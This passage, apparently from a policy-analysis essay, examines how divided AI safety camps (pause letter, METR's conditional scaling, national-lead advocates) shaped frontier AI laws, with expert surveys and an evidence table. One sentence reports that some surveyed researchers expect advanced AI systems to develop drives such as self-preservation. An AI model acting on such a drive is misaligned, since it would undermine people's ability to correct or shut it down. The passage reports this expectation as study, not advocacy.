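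METR offered its five components as a package, and the supporters of conditional scaling agreed that a policy needed a halt clause, but legislators still separated the components. They would probably have done the same to a proposal from a completely united community, so the experts' disagreement explains little about why legislators kept the publication component and dropped the halt clause.

### Did the pause make conditional scaling look moderate?

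Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes a milder one seem reasonable. The timing fits, since METR published its plan as the pause letter's six months were running out. Some members of the European Parliament also used the letter to argue for something milder. The arms control debate provides a precedent. According to Adler, the American peace movement sometimes helped arms controllers whose aims were much more modest than its own.

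However, ChatGPT and the statement on extinction risk alarmed officials in the same months, and either could have made them receptive to METR's plan even without the letter. Even if the letter did help conditional scaling, conditional scaling could still have hurt the pause, as Leahy and Gabe feared.

The effect was not obvious in 2026 either. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a bill far stricter than the 2023 letter, and within a week the administration signed a voluntary accord with six companies. If the bill made any policy look moderate, it was self-regulation rather than conditional scaling.

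### Did governments adopt what every camp wanted?

Despite their disagreements, the signatories of the pause letter, METR and Amodei all wanted outsiders to check AI companies' work. Some form of testing appears in nearly every official text on frontier AI, including those of Presidents Biden and Trump. But no government adopted a general halt, which only the pause camp wanted, or a plan to use a national lead in AI to develop it more cautiously, which advocates of a national lead proposed.

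This resembles Adler's factions, who could act together without agreeing on a final goal. A transparency law can satisfy both someone who sees it as a step towards a halt and someone who thinks it is enough. The chip controls are an awkward exception, because only the national lead program was built around them and they went furthest towards enforcement. But the United States introduced them for military reasons before the programs existed.

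The larger difficulty is that many of the measures everyone wanted were also cheap. The common-core and cheapest-item readings therefore predict similar laws, and telling them apart requires cases where a measure was widely supported but expensive, or cheap but disputed.

| Reading | Evidence that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Division cost the experts influence | The camps unite behind one proposal, and a government that had refused it gives way although companies still object |
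| Governments took the cheapest item | Governments reject a costly measure that every camp supports, or adopt a cheap one that only one camp wants |
| The pause made conditional scaling look moderate | Drafts or messages show officials or companies accepting conditional scaling to head off a moratorium |
| Governments adopted a common core | Governments adopt a costly measure that every camp supports, and ignore cheap ones that only one camp wants |

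Governments may have favored measures that experts agreed on, or measures that cost companies little. These two explanations are the hardest to separate, and independent checking is the best available test of them because all the expert camps wanted some version of it and it is costly for companies. California dropped audits, and federal testing is mostly voluntary. Illinois does require audits, but in the United States as a whole, cost seems to have mattered more than expert agreement.

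Cost doesn't explain everything, though. A sentence in the Action Plan saying who could order a slowdown would have cost nothing, but the administration left it out. It may have disliked the idea or heard it from too few people. Agreement among the camps probably helped make testing the normal response to frontier risk, while cost had more influence on whether governments made testing and outside checks compulsory.

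### Were they ever one community?

These readings assume that the people who feared catastrophe formed a single community. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that they did. They describe how people interested in effective altruism and existential risk merged into one community, which sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so they can influence the debate from several places at once.

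Cross expected social ties like these to help experts overcome their differences, but here they did not produce a common policy. People who read the same forums and had many of the same fears still disagreed about whether companies should stop. The community Ahmed and colleagues describe is therefore real, but it does not meet Haas's definition, which requires a shared policy project.

Its standards of evidence were also weak by Haas's test. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in substance, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. This was a pilot study with one coder, and the statistical upper limit on the share of papers with independent verification was about 28%. Still, the finding is consistent with the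 trouble that companies and governments had with thresholds, since experts who lack a common way to verify results will find it hard to agree on whether a model has become dangerous.

AI researchers as a whole were even more divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters: one saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. About 77% of respondents agreed technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also thought people generally overstated those risks.

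Safety researchers disagreed most with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. They also knew more about the theory of AI safety, and the least worried respondents tended to know the least. Field concludes that better communication should begin with the basic concepts. That may help, but the survey doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to study it.

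The sample was small, and the response rate was 10%. Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came through a single fellowship, which may make safety researchers look more alike than they are. The answers also predate the models of 2026. At the time, 42% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, and that figure would probably be much lower now.

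In 2023, experts' disagreement about whether AI posed a serious danger may have mattered more to officials than their disagreement about how to respond. Even if everyone who feared catastrophe had united behind a halt clause, a minister who didn't want one could still have found respected AI researchers who thought the danger exaggerated. To solve that problem, the three camps would have had to convince the rest of their profession, as most of the scientists in the missile defence debate seem to have been convinced before Congress voted.
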